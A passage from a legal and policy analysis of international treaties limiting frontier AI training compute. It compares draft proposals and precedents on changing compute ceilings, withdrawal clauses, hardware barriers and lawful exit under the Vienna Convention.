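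The group did have the right to sue. Its members' lifetime risk of getting skin cancer from the extra production was between 1 in 129,000 and 1 in 200,000, and the judges inferred that two to four of its nearly half a million members would get the disease. Someone who feared harm from an unlawful training run could cite this ruling, but would have no comparable statistical model of that harm.

The group lost because the judges held that the parties' decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. If they were, Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body, or allowed others to amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. To avoid that constitutional question, the court read the decisions as political commitments. It reasoned that if the members of a treaty on saving fuel later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would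 think American traffic law had changed.

Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a commentary published a week later, described implications far beyond ozone. But Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the holding was narrow. The Protocol had set no conditions for exemptions, so the parties' decisions filled a gap rather than interpreting existing terms. Nothing in the Protocol suggested that those decisions would bind domestic courts.

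A changed compute ceiling would differ from these decisions because the MIRI draft expressly lets the technical body modify the number. It would be closer to an "adjustment" under the Protocol, a change to the phase-out schedule that needs no ratification. The Clean Air Act accepts adjustments in advance by defining the Protocol to include them. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on whether Congress may accept them this way. Congress was more cautious in 1998, when it told the EPA to follow the Protocol's methyl bromide schedule as it stood on 21 October of that year, and no stricter one.

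The EU's AI Act also lets an executive body change a threshold, but the EU's legislators keep control. Article 51 allows the European Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold by a delegated act, a rule that changes non-essential parts of a law. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power. The change applies uniformly in all member states. But three to six months is far too slow for the emergencies the Director-General's power is meant for.

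Negotiators have several ways to let a ceiling change:

| Method | Speed | Uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment that each state ratifies | Often years | Old and new ceilings coexist until every state has ratified |
| Opt-out period | Months | States that object keep the old ceiling |
| Standing statutory delegation | Days to months | One ceiling, unless a legislature or court ends the delegation |
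| Fixed range for changes | Days within the range, years outside it | One ceiling within the range |

With an opt-out period, a change binds every state that does not object in time. The World Health Organization changes its health regulations this way. Its members adopted amendments in June 2024 that took effect in September 2025, but the United States rejected them in July 2025. If a major AI power rejected a lower ceiling, the others would probably not keep to it for long. A government that does not object accepts the change internationally, but this does not put the new ceiling into national law.

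A statute can authorise changes to the ceiling in advance, as the Clean Air Act does for adjustments. Since 2015, British ministers have had a similar power to make shipping rules that refer to international standards as amended from time to time. In the United States, it would be safer to have a federal agency adopt each new ceiling as its own regulation. Courts have long allowed Congress to delegate to agencies if it gives them a guiding principle. However, the agency would need some freedom to refuse, so the American ceiling could differ from everyone else's. A normal regulation also takes months, though agencies can skip public consultation in an emergency.

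The fixed range makes any delegation easier to defend because legislators have approved the limits within which the ceiling can change. A treaty might let the technical body set the ceiling anywhere between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds each year, the body would reach the bottom of this range in about two years, and the parties would then need an amendment to lower the ceiling further.

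A first agreement would probably work best with a fixed range, a national agency that adopts each change, and a separate emergency power for that agency to order a pause. Suppose the Director-General lowers the ceiling to 3 × 10^23 FLOP while an American company is training a model that has already used 5 × 10^23. The company has committed no crime, because its run was lawful when it passed the new ceiling. The agency could still order it to stop for 30 days, and the government would probably not have to compensate the company for the delay. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle the landowners to compensation.

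## Writing the withdrawal clause

If the United States and China lowered the compute ceiling under the MIRI draft, a country such as Brazil could only obey or leave. Negotiators have to decide in advance the grounds on which a state may leave and how much notice it must give, because a government that already wants to leave will not agree to strict terms.

Some treaties have no exit clause. Many let any party leave after a notice period, and arms control treaties usually also require the state to judge that its supreme interests are in danger. A treaty can also expire on a fixed date unless the parties renew it, or it can set conditions under which the parties will relax its limits.

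### Easy exit and its price

Governments join a treaty more readily if they know they can leave. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examines withdrawal clauses partly as an incentive to join. But each party also has to plan for the others leaving. If China could leave on a month's notice, the US government would want American companies to keep their largest clusters and training teams ready. China might then take those preparations as a sign that the US meant to leave first.

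An economics working paper, *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), models governments that are unsure what policies they will want in future. In the model, the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation, and some risk of withdrawal remains even at that level. If this result for economic agreements carries over to AI, states with an easy way out might settle for a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP where they would otherwise have accepted 10^24.

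States will also disagree about how easy exit should be. Meyer (2010) argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* that a state expecting to become more powerful will often ask for easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. Finke (2026) assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that Chinese models remain about seven months behind American ones. If Chinese leaders expect to close that gap, they have a reason to ask for a short notice period, and American leaders have a reason to refuse.

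### What existing treaties allow

In *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019), Duke University law professor Laurence Helfer writes that he knows of no treaty that expressly forbids withdrawal. Some treaties, such as the UN Charter, have no withdrawal clause. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that a party to such a treaty may not leave unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that has this right must give 12 months' notice.

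A treaty that caps compute but has no exit clause would probably be hard to leave lawfully. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) describes how Humphrey Waldock, who was drafting rules on treaties for the UN's International Law Commission, proposed in 1963 a list of treaties that should continue indefinitely if they had no exit clause. The list included disarmament treaties. It divided the commission, which chose the vaguer wording of Article 56. Negotiators who want to rule out withdrawal should therefore say so in the text, though the United States and China seem unlikely to accept such a clause.

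A party can leave the Council of Europe's AI convention at any time without giving a reason. The Paris Agreement on climate change also requires no reason, but a state cannot give notice in its first three years as a party. Most arms control treaties let a state leave if "it decides" that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in danger, wording that leaves the judgement to the state.

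| Treaty | Grounds | Notice | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Supreme interests; must state the events | 3 months | North Korea, 2003; disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Supreme interests; must state the events | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Supreme interests; must state the events | 90 days | None |
| Landmine convention (1997) | Any; must explain its reasons | 6 months, longer during armed conflict | Five states gave notice in 2025 |
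| Paris Agreement (2015) | Any | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, 2020 and 2026 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Supreme interests; must state the events | 12 months, longer during armed conflict | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Any | 3 months, then to the first day of the next month | Not yet in force |

The periods come from the treaties themselves. Finke's appendix gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X of that treaty requires three.

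A three-month notice period would be unusually short for a treaty that sets a compute ceiling. Each party to such a treaty would be tempted to cheat while the others comply, and Helfer reports Koremenos's finding that treaties with this enforcement problem tend to have longer notice periods.

A long notice period also gives the other parties time to bargain with the departing state, though this may not persuade it to stay. The United States gave the International Labour Organization two years' notice in November 1975, complaining that the organization had become too political. Helfer writes that reforms kept the United States in, but it left in November 1977 and did not return until 1980.

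### The landmine withdrawals of 2025

Five recent withdrawals from the convention banning anti-personnel landmines tested its ordinary notice period and its clause on armed conflict. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. All five border Russia, which never joined the convention and has used such mines extensively in Ukraine. None of the five was at war, so the armed-conflict clause did not delay their withdrawals, which took effect six months after notice, the last in February 2026.

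The notice period applied as written but did not change any government's mind. The other parties could protest, but they had no way to remove the Russian threat. In July 2025, officials in Finland and Lithuania were already planning to start producing mines the following year.

Ukraine could not leave the Ottawa Convention in the same way. Under Article 20, if a state is in an armed conflict when the six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. Ukraine's president signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025. According to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), Ukraine was the first state to refuse its obligations under the convention during an ongoing conflict. In Media Center Ukraine's *Withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention involves key procedural hurdles for Ukraine* (2025), member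 of parliament Fedir Venislavskyi acknowledged that the countdown stops "until the armed conflict ends".

Ukraine's foreign ministry defended withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the invasion when Ukraine joined, that Russia's mines gave the aggressor an advantage, and that the ban restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025).

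On 17 July 2025 Ukraine suspended the mine ban convention instead of withdrawing from it, as the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) recounts. Ukraine relied on a fundamental change of circumstances, a ground in the general law of treaties that the convention's withdrawal clause does not mention. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) argued that this ground does not apply to armed conflict. Norway, Switzerland, Colombia and others formally objected. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, the parties rejected the suspension at their next annual meeting and reaffirmed that the convention applies during war.

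Ukraine could not lawfully withdraw because of the clause on armed conflict, but the clause did not keep its government committed to the ban. A similar clause in an AI treaty would prevent the United States from withdrawing while it was fighting anywhere, even in a small conflict unrelated to AI. The Senate would probably reject it. A government in a major war would also have the strongest reasons to ignore the clause, so negotiators would do better to leave it out.

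All six governments acted because of a state outside the convention. The same could happen under a compute ceiling if a country that had refused to join began a large training run.

### How fast a state could train after leaving

An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 50 per cent utilisation, training runs would take the following times.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
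|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 7.7 months |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

Each run would take a quarter longer at 40 per cent utilisation. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP using 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed.

A state that left the treaty with 100,000 chips intact could exceed a training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on its first day outside. Extending the notice period from three months to 12 would delay that day by nine months but wouldn't slow the training run. The state could use the extra time to prepare data and test its code on runs below the ceiling.

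The United States did something similar with missile defence. In December 2001 it gave notice that it was withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Two days later, it began work in Alaska on silos for interceptor missiles.

A longer notice period therefore reduces the danger only if somebody removes, disables or restricts the chips before it ends.

### MIRI's terms: 12 months and no chips

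Article XV of the MIRI draft gives the agreement unlimited duration and lets a party withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent, but their clause omits the convention's requirement that the withdrawing party state what those events are. Negotiators should restore this requirement, since the other parties can try to remove a danger only if they know what it is.

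During the 12 months, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or run AI systems above the agreement's thresholds after it leaves. It must either send all its covered chip clusters (those larger than 16 H100-equivalents) to a place outside its territory under control that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. The same applies to advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go further than the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties.

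The year should be long enough for the physical work. If a server holds eight chips, a data centre with 100,000 chips has 12,500 servers. To finish in a year, inspectors would have to deal with 50 servers each working day. A country with 5 million chips would have 625,000 servers, or 2,500 a day, which would take many teams working at once. The draft gives parties only 120 days at the start of the agreement to find their clusters and bring them into declared facilities.

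However, Article XV doesn't suspend the departing state's vote on the Executive Council. If China were withdrawing, it could veto every proposed destination for its chips until much of the year had passed. The version of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids this by letting an international agency approve the destination.

It is also unclear whether a state that keeps its chips has left the agreement after 12 months. Helfer explains that a withdrawal has no effect unless the state meets the treaty's conditions for withdrawing. If certification is such a condition, the state remains bound by the ceiling. But a court might read Article XV as making certification a separate duty, in which case the state would have left the agreement but also breached it.

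The duty to remove chips does not cover sets of 16 or fewer. After leaving, a state could connect 60 such sets, giving it 960 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 24 days. The chips would cost about 30 million dollars at 2025 prices. The certificate would therefore have to cover the country's total stock of chips, which is harder to inspect than its data centres.

The draft also includes provisions meant to prevent a state from building up capacity before it leaves. The Executive Council may cap the number of AI chips produced each year. Any transfer of chip-making equipment also needs the Council's approval, which must take into account the risk that the recipient will withdraw. Scher and colleagues are particularly worried that a country might join, build a chip industry with the other parties' help and then leave.

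These terms would deter a government that simply wanted to win a race, but they are much less suited to one that is leaving because a country outside the agreement has started training a dangerous model. That government would have to give up its chips just when it thought it needed them most, and would probably refuse. Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to stop the outsider instead, with sanctions first and force as a last resort. The departing state has less reason to leave if the coalition can do that, but otherwise Article XV requires it to give up its chips while facing a rival.

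### Finke's terms: five years and short notice

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, assumes that China and the NATO countries sign an agreement limiting training compute, while some states with weaker AI industries stay out. He considers the possibility that the coalition cannot stop these outsiders. He also assumes that nobody can remotely shut down another country's chips, so the parties comply mainly to protect their reputations.

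His agreement would last five years. A new organisation would spend that time working out when the parties could safely relax the limits. The parties would have to agree on its proposals, and if they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also leave early, with four months' notice, because of extraordinary events.

Finke derives the four-month notice period from the time it takes to build a data centre. He imagines an outside state that has enough chips to train a model at the agreement's limit and is starting to build a facility for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to figures he cites from the research institute Epoch AI. A party that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time the outside state was ready. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice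 periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

The calculation depends on intelligence services noticing the construction at once. If they needed two months to find the site, the outsider would have two months to train before the departing party could start. With 100,000 H100s, the outsider could finish two runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time.

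The notice period also depends on the compute ceiling. Finke assumes a limit roughly equal to what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. An outsider could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP with 1,000 chips in 23 days. It could put them in an existing building, so by Finke's method the notice period would have to be a few weeks or less. Finke recognises that construction could be faster at the smallest scale an agreement restricts.

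Finke proposes four months' notice to protect the departing state from an outsider, while MIRI proposes 12 months to protect the remaining parties from the departing state. Under Finke's terms, China could leave with its data centres intact and be training a much larger model within hours of the notice period ending. The other parties would have little choice but to prepare to leave too.

Finke would not include a withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers. That treaty is a precedent for a long fixed term, but it did eventually let states leave. It ran until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone on or after that date by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Its naval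 architects were already designing the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty allowed, and a shipyard began building it in 1937.

Finke himself warns that AI developers could prepare for the end of a five-year term in the same way. A fixed term also weakens the supreme-interests clause as the term nears its end, because a government that wanted to leave in the fourth year could wait and refuse to renew instead of claiming an extraordinary event.

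The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a better renewal clause. It provided for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The conference could not let the treaty lapse, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. New START allowed only one extension of up to five years. The United States and Russia used it in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

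An AI agreement could follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continue unless most parties, including the United States and China, voted to end it. Each government would still have to justify the limits at home every few years, but one government's refusal could not end the agreement.

### Conditions for relaxing the limits

States would have less reason to leave the treaty if they expected its limits to loosen once training larger models became safe. Finke judges possible conditions for loosening the limits by whether they track the danger, whether the parties can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar. For example, a calendar date is easy to verify but unrelated to the danger, while progress in safety research is closely related to it but hard to measure.

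Negotiators could make relaxing the limits conditional on a test in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. Finke describes a safety system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours in total. None of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. But in a later public challenge, several participants succeeded within five days. Negotiators who had relied on the first test would have relaxed the limits too early.

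The parties could also count incidents involving AI. Finke reports that one database recorded 370 in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But anyone who wanted to keep the limits in place could cause incidents deliberately, and a year with few incidents while models are small would be weak evidence about larger models.

Alternatively, a council of experts could decide when to end the limits. Its members and the governments might weigh unemployment against the risk of extinction very differently, and governments would be reluctant to let the council overrule them. That is why Finke leaves the conditions for ending the limits to a later decision by the parties, based on the new organisation's proposals. Waiting is sensible at first because researchers do not yet agree on what would make a larger model safe, but it means states would join without knowing those conditions.

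In the MIRI draft, the limits continue until the Executive Council changes them, so either the United States or China could keep them in place indefinitely, whatever the evidence showed. Under Finke's draft, by contrast, the agreement appears to lapse if the parties can't agree on anything after five years. Which default is better depends mainly on whether ending the limits too early would be worse than keeping them too long, and anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously should prefer MIRI's.

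When the danger comes from a state outside the treaty, the parties can also relax the limits for all of them instead of withdrawing. After Japan left the naval limits, Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in 1936 that kept the 35,000-ton maximum for a battleship but let them exceed it if an outsider did. In June 1938, when Japan would not disclose what it was building, they raised the maximum to 45,000 tons and remained bound by the rest of the treaty.

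### Hardware that makes leaving harder

A withdrawal clause cannot physically stop a state from keeping its chips. Scher and colleagues therefore mention three technical barriers that parties could add, though their draft requires none of them.

Under a mutual shut-off, American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's covered clusters that would let either side permanently disable the other's chips. A switch would work in seconds, so the departing state could not complete even a 5.6-hour run. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes similar switches for a joint project to build AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. Leaders of every founding member would have access to the switches, mainly to guard against the United States taking over the project's data centres.

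The switches would be dangerous in a crisis. Each government would know the other could destroy its AI infrastructure without warning, so it might use its own switch first. A hacker who gained access could do the same damage. The chips' owner also has physical possession of them, so it might remove the switch before announcing a withdrawal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure controls on chips would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months.

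New chips could have a lock that stops them working unless several governments regularly renew their licence. If a state withdrew, the others would not renew the licences for its chips. This is safer than an off switch because nobody has to take a destructive step during a crisis, and the parties can restore a licence if the dispute ends.

The licences would have to be very short to enforce the ceiling by themselves. With a 30-day licence, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP before the chips stopped. A week would be enough for 3 × 10^25. To prevent a run of 10^24, the licence would have to expire within 5.6 hours. Hospitals and banks that relied on those chips would then need foreign approval several times a day. Existing chips would also remain unlocked until they wore out or their owners replaced them, and a country with its own chip factories could secretly make chips without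 locks.

**Data centres in third countries.** The parties could put important data centres in countries that would seize or destroy them if their owner withdrew from the agreement. This barrier to withdrawal would depend on the host country, which might itself leave the agreement or give in to pressure from a much stronger state. Neither the United States nor China is likely to put military computing in such a country.

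Moving only some of the chips abroad would achieve little. Forethought proposes to keep half the project's computing capacity in the United States and half in other founding countries. If the United States left and lost the foreign half, a training run on the remaining chips would take only twice as long, about 47 days instead of 23. Forethought also suggests encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founding members, who could unlock them only if two thirds agreed. That would do more to protect a finished model than to prevent a new training run. Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. It is an interim arrangement that members must replace within five years of developing such AI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

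Licences are the most promising of these barriers, but they need to work alongside inspections. Training an AI model currently requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. If inspectors slowed those connections when a state gave notice of withdrawal, its chips could keep serving hospitals and banks but would be much less useful for training.

### A combined clause

A clause could keep MIRI's removal of chips, fill the gaps in Article XV and deal with outsiders separately:

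> (1) A Party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events connected with this Treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It shall notify all other Parties and the technical body, and describe the events. (2) Within 14 days of its notice, the Party shall let inspectors slow the connections between chips in every covered cluster, so that no cluster can train a model above the training limits. (3) The Party shall then disable its AI chips or move them to a state listed in the annex, starting with the largest cluster. It may keep as many chips as the annex allows for the whole country. It may not vote on decisions about its own withdrawal. (4) The withdrawal takes effect 12 months after the notice or when the technical body certifies that the Party has carried out (3), whichever is later. If the body refuses to certify, the Party may ask an arbitrator to decide within 30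 days. (5) If a state outside this Treaty is training a model above the training limits or preparing to do so, any Party may call a meeting within seven days. The Parties may raise the limits for all of them by a two-thirds vote that includes the United States and China.

Paragraph 4 makes certification a condition of leaving, so a state that keeps its chips remains bound by the ceiling. The arbitrator protects a withdrawing state from a technical body that refuses to certify for political reasons. Paragraph 5 follows the 1936 naval treaty and gives a worried government an alternative to withdrawal, though this would not satisfy a government whose main rival could block the vote.

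The United States or China could still give notice and refuse to let the inspectors touch any cables. But the other parties would learn of the refusal within 14 days, while the treaty still bound the state, and would have more than 11 months to respond before it could claim to have left.

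## Leaving lawfully under international law

Even when a supreme-interests clause lets a state judge its own reasons for leaving a treaty, the other parties can reject its withdrawal notice as defective and continue to treat it as bound. Most of the rules for settling such disputes come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

### The routes the Vienna Convention allows

Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave a treaty only by a route in the treaty itself or in the Convention. Article 54 lets a party leave under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. In 2020, 23 EU countries used the consent route to end their investment treaties with one another. Brazil could leave an AI agreement by that route only if every other party consented. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 usually rules out leaving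 without such consent.

The Convention also recognises some grounds that do not depend on a treaty's exit clause. The two most relevant to AI are a material breach by another party (Article 60) and a fundamental change of circumstances (Article 62). A government might turn to them if the treaty had no exit clause, or if it thought it could not wait out a 12-month notice period.

Under Article 65, a state that relies on one of these grounds must notify the other parties in writing of what it intends to do and why. They then have at least three months to object, except in cases of "special urgency", which the Convention does not define. If no party objects, the state may go ahead. If any party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they have not reached one after 12 months, Article 66 allows any of them to start conciliation, which leads to a non-binding report.

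Article 67 requires a formal document for the act of leaving itself, whichever route the state uses. If someone other than the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs it, the other parties may ask for proof of that person's authority. Article 68, as published by IHRDA, an African human-rights institute, allows a state to revoke its notice "at any time before it takes effect".

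These procedures would bind the two leading AI powers only weakly. The United States never ratified the Convention, and China joined it in 1997 with a reservation against Article 66, so neither could force the other into conciliation. It is also unclear how much of Article 65 binds the United States as customary law. In 1997 the International Court of Justice noted that both sides in a dispute over Danube dams agreed that Articles 65 to 67 broadly reflect customary law. A year later the European Court of Justice held that the specific steps in Article 65 were not customary law. Negotiators of an AI treaty should therefore write the steps they want into its text.

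### Hungary and the Danube dams

The dam dispute is also the leading case on breach and changed circumstances. In a 1977 treaty, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams at Gabčíkovo, in what is now Slovakia, and at Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary stopped work in 1989, during the collapse of communist rule and protests about the environmental damage. Czechoslovakia then began building a channel on its own territory to divert the river without Hungary's help. On 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end six days later.

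The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) entered into force only in January 1980, after the two countries had made their treaty, so the court applied its Articles 60 to 62 as customary law.

Hungary argued that circumstances had changed fundamentally because communism had fallen, the project had become less profitable, and scientists knew more about its environmental effects. The judges replied that the political system was not an essential basis of an agreement about energy and flood control, and that profits had not fallen enough to transform either side's obligations. They did not consider the new environmental knowledge completely unforeseen, since several articles of the treaty allowed the parties to adapt the project. They added that a plea of changed circumstances should succeed only in exceptional cases, to keep treaties stable.

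Hungary also accused Czechoslovakia of a material breach. The court agreed that diverting the Danube breached the treaty, but Czechoslovakia did not divert it until October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice. Building the channel was only preparation, so Hungary had acted too early. Hungary had also helped cause the breach by abandoning its own share of the work.

The International Court of Justice held by 11 votes to 4 that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty about the dams, which was still binding eight years after Hungary stopped building. The court's press release, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), reports that the judges found both states in breach and told them to carry out the treaty, taking account of what had happened since 1989.

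### A rival's secret training run

Suppose 30 states, including the United States and China, have joined a treaty that caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. US intelligence agencies conclude that China has secretly trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Article 60 defines a material breach as an unlawful repudiation of the treaty, or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. The ceiling is clearly such a provision, but the definition depends on the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation, so even an accidental run of 1.05 × 10^24 might qualify. The treaty should therefore set its own threshold for a serious breach, as treaties are free to do.

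What the other parties may do depends on how many of them act together:

| Who acts | What they may do | Towards whom |
|---|---|---|
| All the other parties, unanimously | Suspend or terminate the treaty | The violator alone, or everyone |
| A party specially affected by the breach | Suspend it | The violator |
| Any other party, if the breach radically changes every party's position | Suspend it for itself | Everyone |

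The article's drafters had disarmament treaties in mind for the last row, and a treaty capping compute would fit there too. The United States could therefore suspend its own duties without the other parties' consent, but could not terminate the treaty alone. If the treaty were only between the United States and China, the United States could do either alone.

If one state suspends the ceiling for itself under the last row, others are likely to follow. Once the United States had done so, for example, Japan or France could do the same. Article 72 of the Convention requires states to refrain, during a suspension, from acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. A government that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP during that time would arguably break this rule, because the model would still exist when the ceiling applied again.

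A state could easily repeat Hungary's mistake of treating preparation as a breach. If satellites showed a hall for 100,000 chips being built in a Chinese desert, the construction would not breach the ceiling, just as Czechoslovakia did not breach the dam treaty by digging a channel. Negotiators can avoid this problem by making the preparation itself unlawful, as the MIRI draft does when it forbids unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

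Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets states suspend or end a treaty over a material breach, sets no standard for proving the breach. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the area. But the inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips might draw 140 megawatts, which outsiders could detect from its power lines and waste heat. They could not easily tell whether the chips were training a new model or serving an old one to customers, and China, if accused of a breach, would presumably claim they were serving an old one.

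Governments have acted on less evidence of a breach than a court would want. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and gave it 60 days to comply. Russia denied that the missile had a prohibited range. The United States published little of its intelligence, but its NATO allies accepted the conclusion. In February 2019 the United States suspended the treaty and also gave six months' notice under the exit clause, so the treaty ended that August whether or not the accusation was correct. A state that suspects a secret training run would be wise to give notice under the exit clause too, because its withdrawal would then not depend on proving the breach.

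The three-month notice period in Article 65 would be too long for such a case, because a violator with 100,000 H100s could complete three more runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time. The United States would certainly claim the exception for special urgency, and nobody would have the authority to decide whether it was right.

A party might instead respond to a breach by starting a large training run of its own and calling it a countermeasure. Slovakia defended its diversion of the Danube that way and lost, because taking 80 to 90 per cent of the shared water was disproportionate to Hungary's breach. A party that answered a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP with one of 10^27 would face the same objection. An AI treaty would do better to have its technical body investigate within a few weeks, and to let the other parties suspend specified duties once that body confirms a breach.

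### An outside state nears the frontier

In the second scenario, no party has broken the treaty, but a country that never joined, and that was years behind when the others signed, is suddenly close to building more capable models than the parties have. Finke considers this a likely case for Article 62.

The article applies only if the change is fundamental and the parties did not foresee it. The old circumstances must also have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations they still have to perform.

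The main obstacle to relying on Article 62 is its requirement that the parties did not foresee the change. Scher and colleagues and Finke himself all plan for outsiders. Negotiators would too, and a court would find the danger discussed at length in the records of the negotiations. The argument would be weaker still if the treaty also provided for raising the limits when an outsider trains a large model, because the Danube judges treated that kind of provision as evidence of foresight.

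A lawyer for the departing state could answer that the parties foresaw outsiders in general but not this one. They might have expected a rival to buy 100,000 chips over several years, but not a discovery that would let it match their best models with 1,000. The change in scale might then be great enough to count as unforeseen. But the drafters knew that algorithms improve, so the discovery would have to be far beyond what they had planned for.

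The last condition is also hard to meet. A duty not to train above 10^24 FLOP stays the same even if an outsider is catching up, though obeying it becomes more dangerous. In a 1973 dispute about Icelandic fishing limits, the International Court of Justice accepted that a heavier burden can be enough, but only if it makes performance essentially different from what the parties undertook. Supporters of Finke's view could argue that the parties promised mutual restraint and now face unilateral disarmament. This argument is reasonable, but no court has accepted a similar one for an arms control treaty.

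Changed circumstances have occasionally worked as a ground for suspending a treaty. In 1991 the European Community suspended trade concessions to Yugoslavia because the country was collapsing into war. A German wine importer that had to pay the higher duty challenged the decision, and in 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld it, although the court checked only for a manifest error. The trade agreement had no provision for a civil war. The landmine convention does provide for war, and when Ukraine invoked changed circumstances to suspend it, the other parties rejected the suspension.

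Finke's case could succeed, but probably won't if the treaty is well drafted. A worried government would be much safer relying on an express clause on outsiders, or on the ordinary exit clause, which applies regardless of what the parties foresaw.

### Russia's suspension of New START

On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. He signed the suspension into law a week later. Russia alleged, as Finke notes, that the United States was not complying with the treaty, and it also cited American support for Ukraine. It promised to keep to the limits on warheads and launchers but stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges.

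New START let a party withdraw on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension. That alone did not make Russia's suspension unlawful, since Articles 60 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties can justify suspending a treaty as well as leaving it. But Russia would have had to prove a material breach or an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances, and it acted within a week instead of giving the United States three months to object. Russia complained about how the United States had converted some launchers and bombers, but a joint commission was already handling that old dispute. The United States complained that Russia had been refusing inspections since August 2022.

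The American government called the suspension legally invalid. It then withheld its own data and inspections and described this as a lawful countermeasure. No court ruled on either claim. Neither side withdrew before the treaty expired.

A similar suspension would do more damage to an AI agreement, because states can count missile silos fairly well by satellite but cannot count floating-point operations that way. If a party suspended inspections but promised to respect the ceiling, the others would have to take its word, and the suspending party might still keep its vote on the treaty's council. The treaty should therefore forbid suspension except after a confirmed breach, and keep the inspectors in place even then.

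### North Korea and the missing day

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected undeclared nuclear waste. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving, citing American and South Korean military exercises and bias at the IAEA. The treaty requires three months' notice, so the withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June.

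On 11 June, after talks with the United States in New York, North Korea announced that it was suspending the withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary". It stayed in the treaty on those terms for almost ten years. On 10 January 2003, after a new dispute over uranium enrichment, it declared that the withdrawal would take effect immediately. It reasoned that it had already served all but one day of its notice period, so it would leave the treaty on 11 January.

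The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice but makes no provision for pausing one. This leaves at least three readings:

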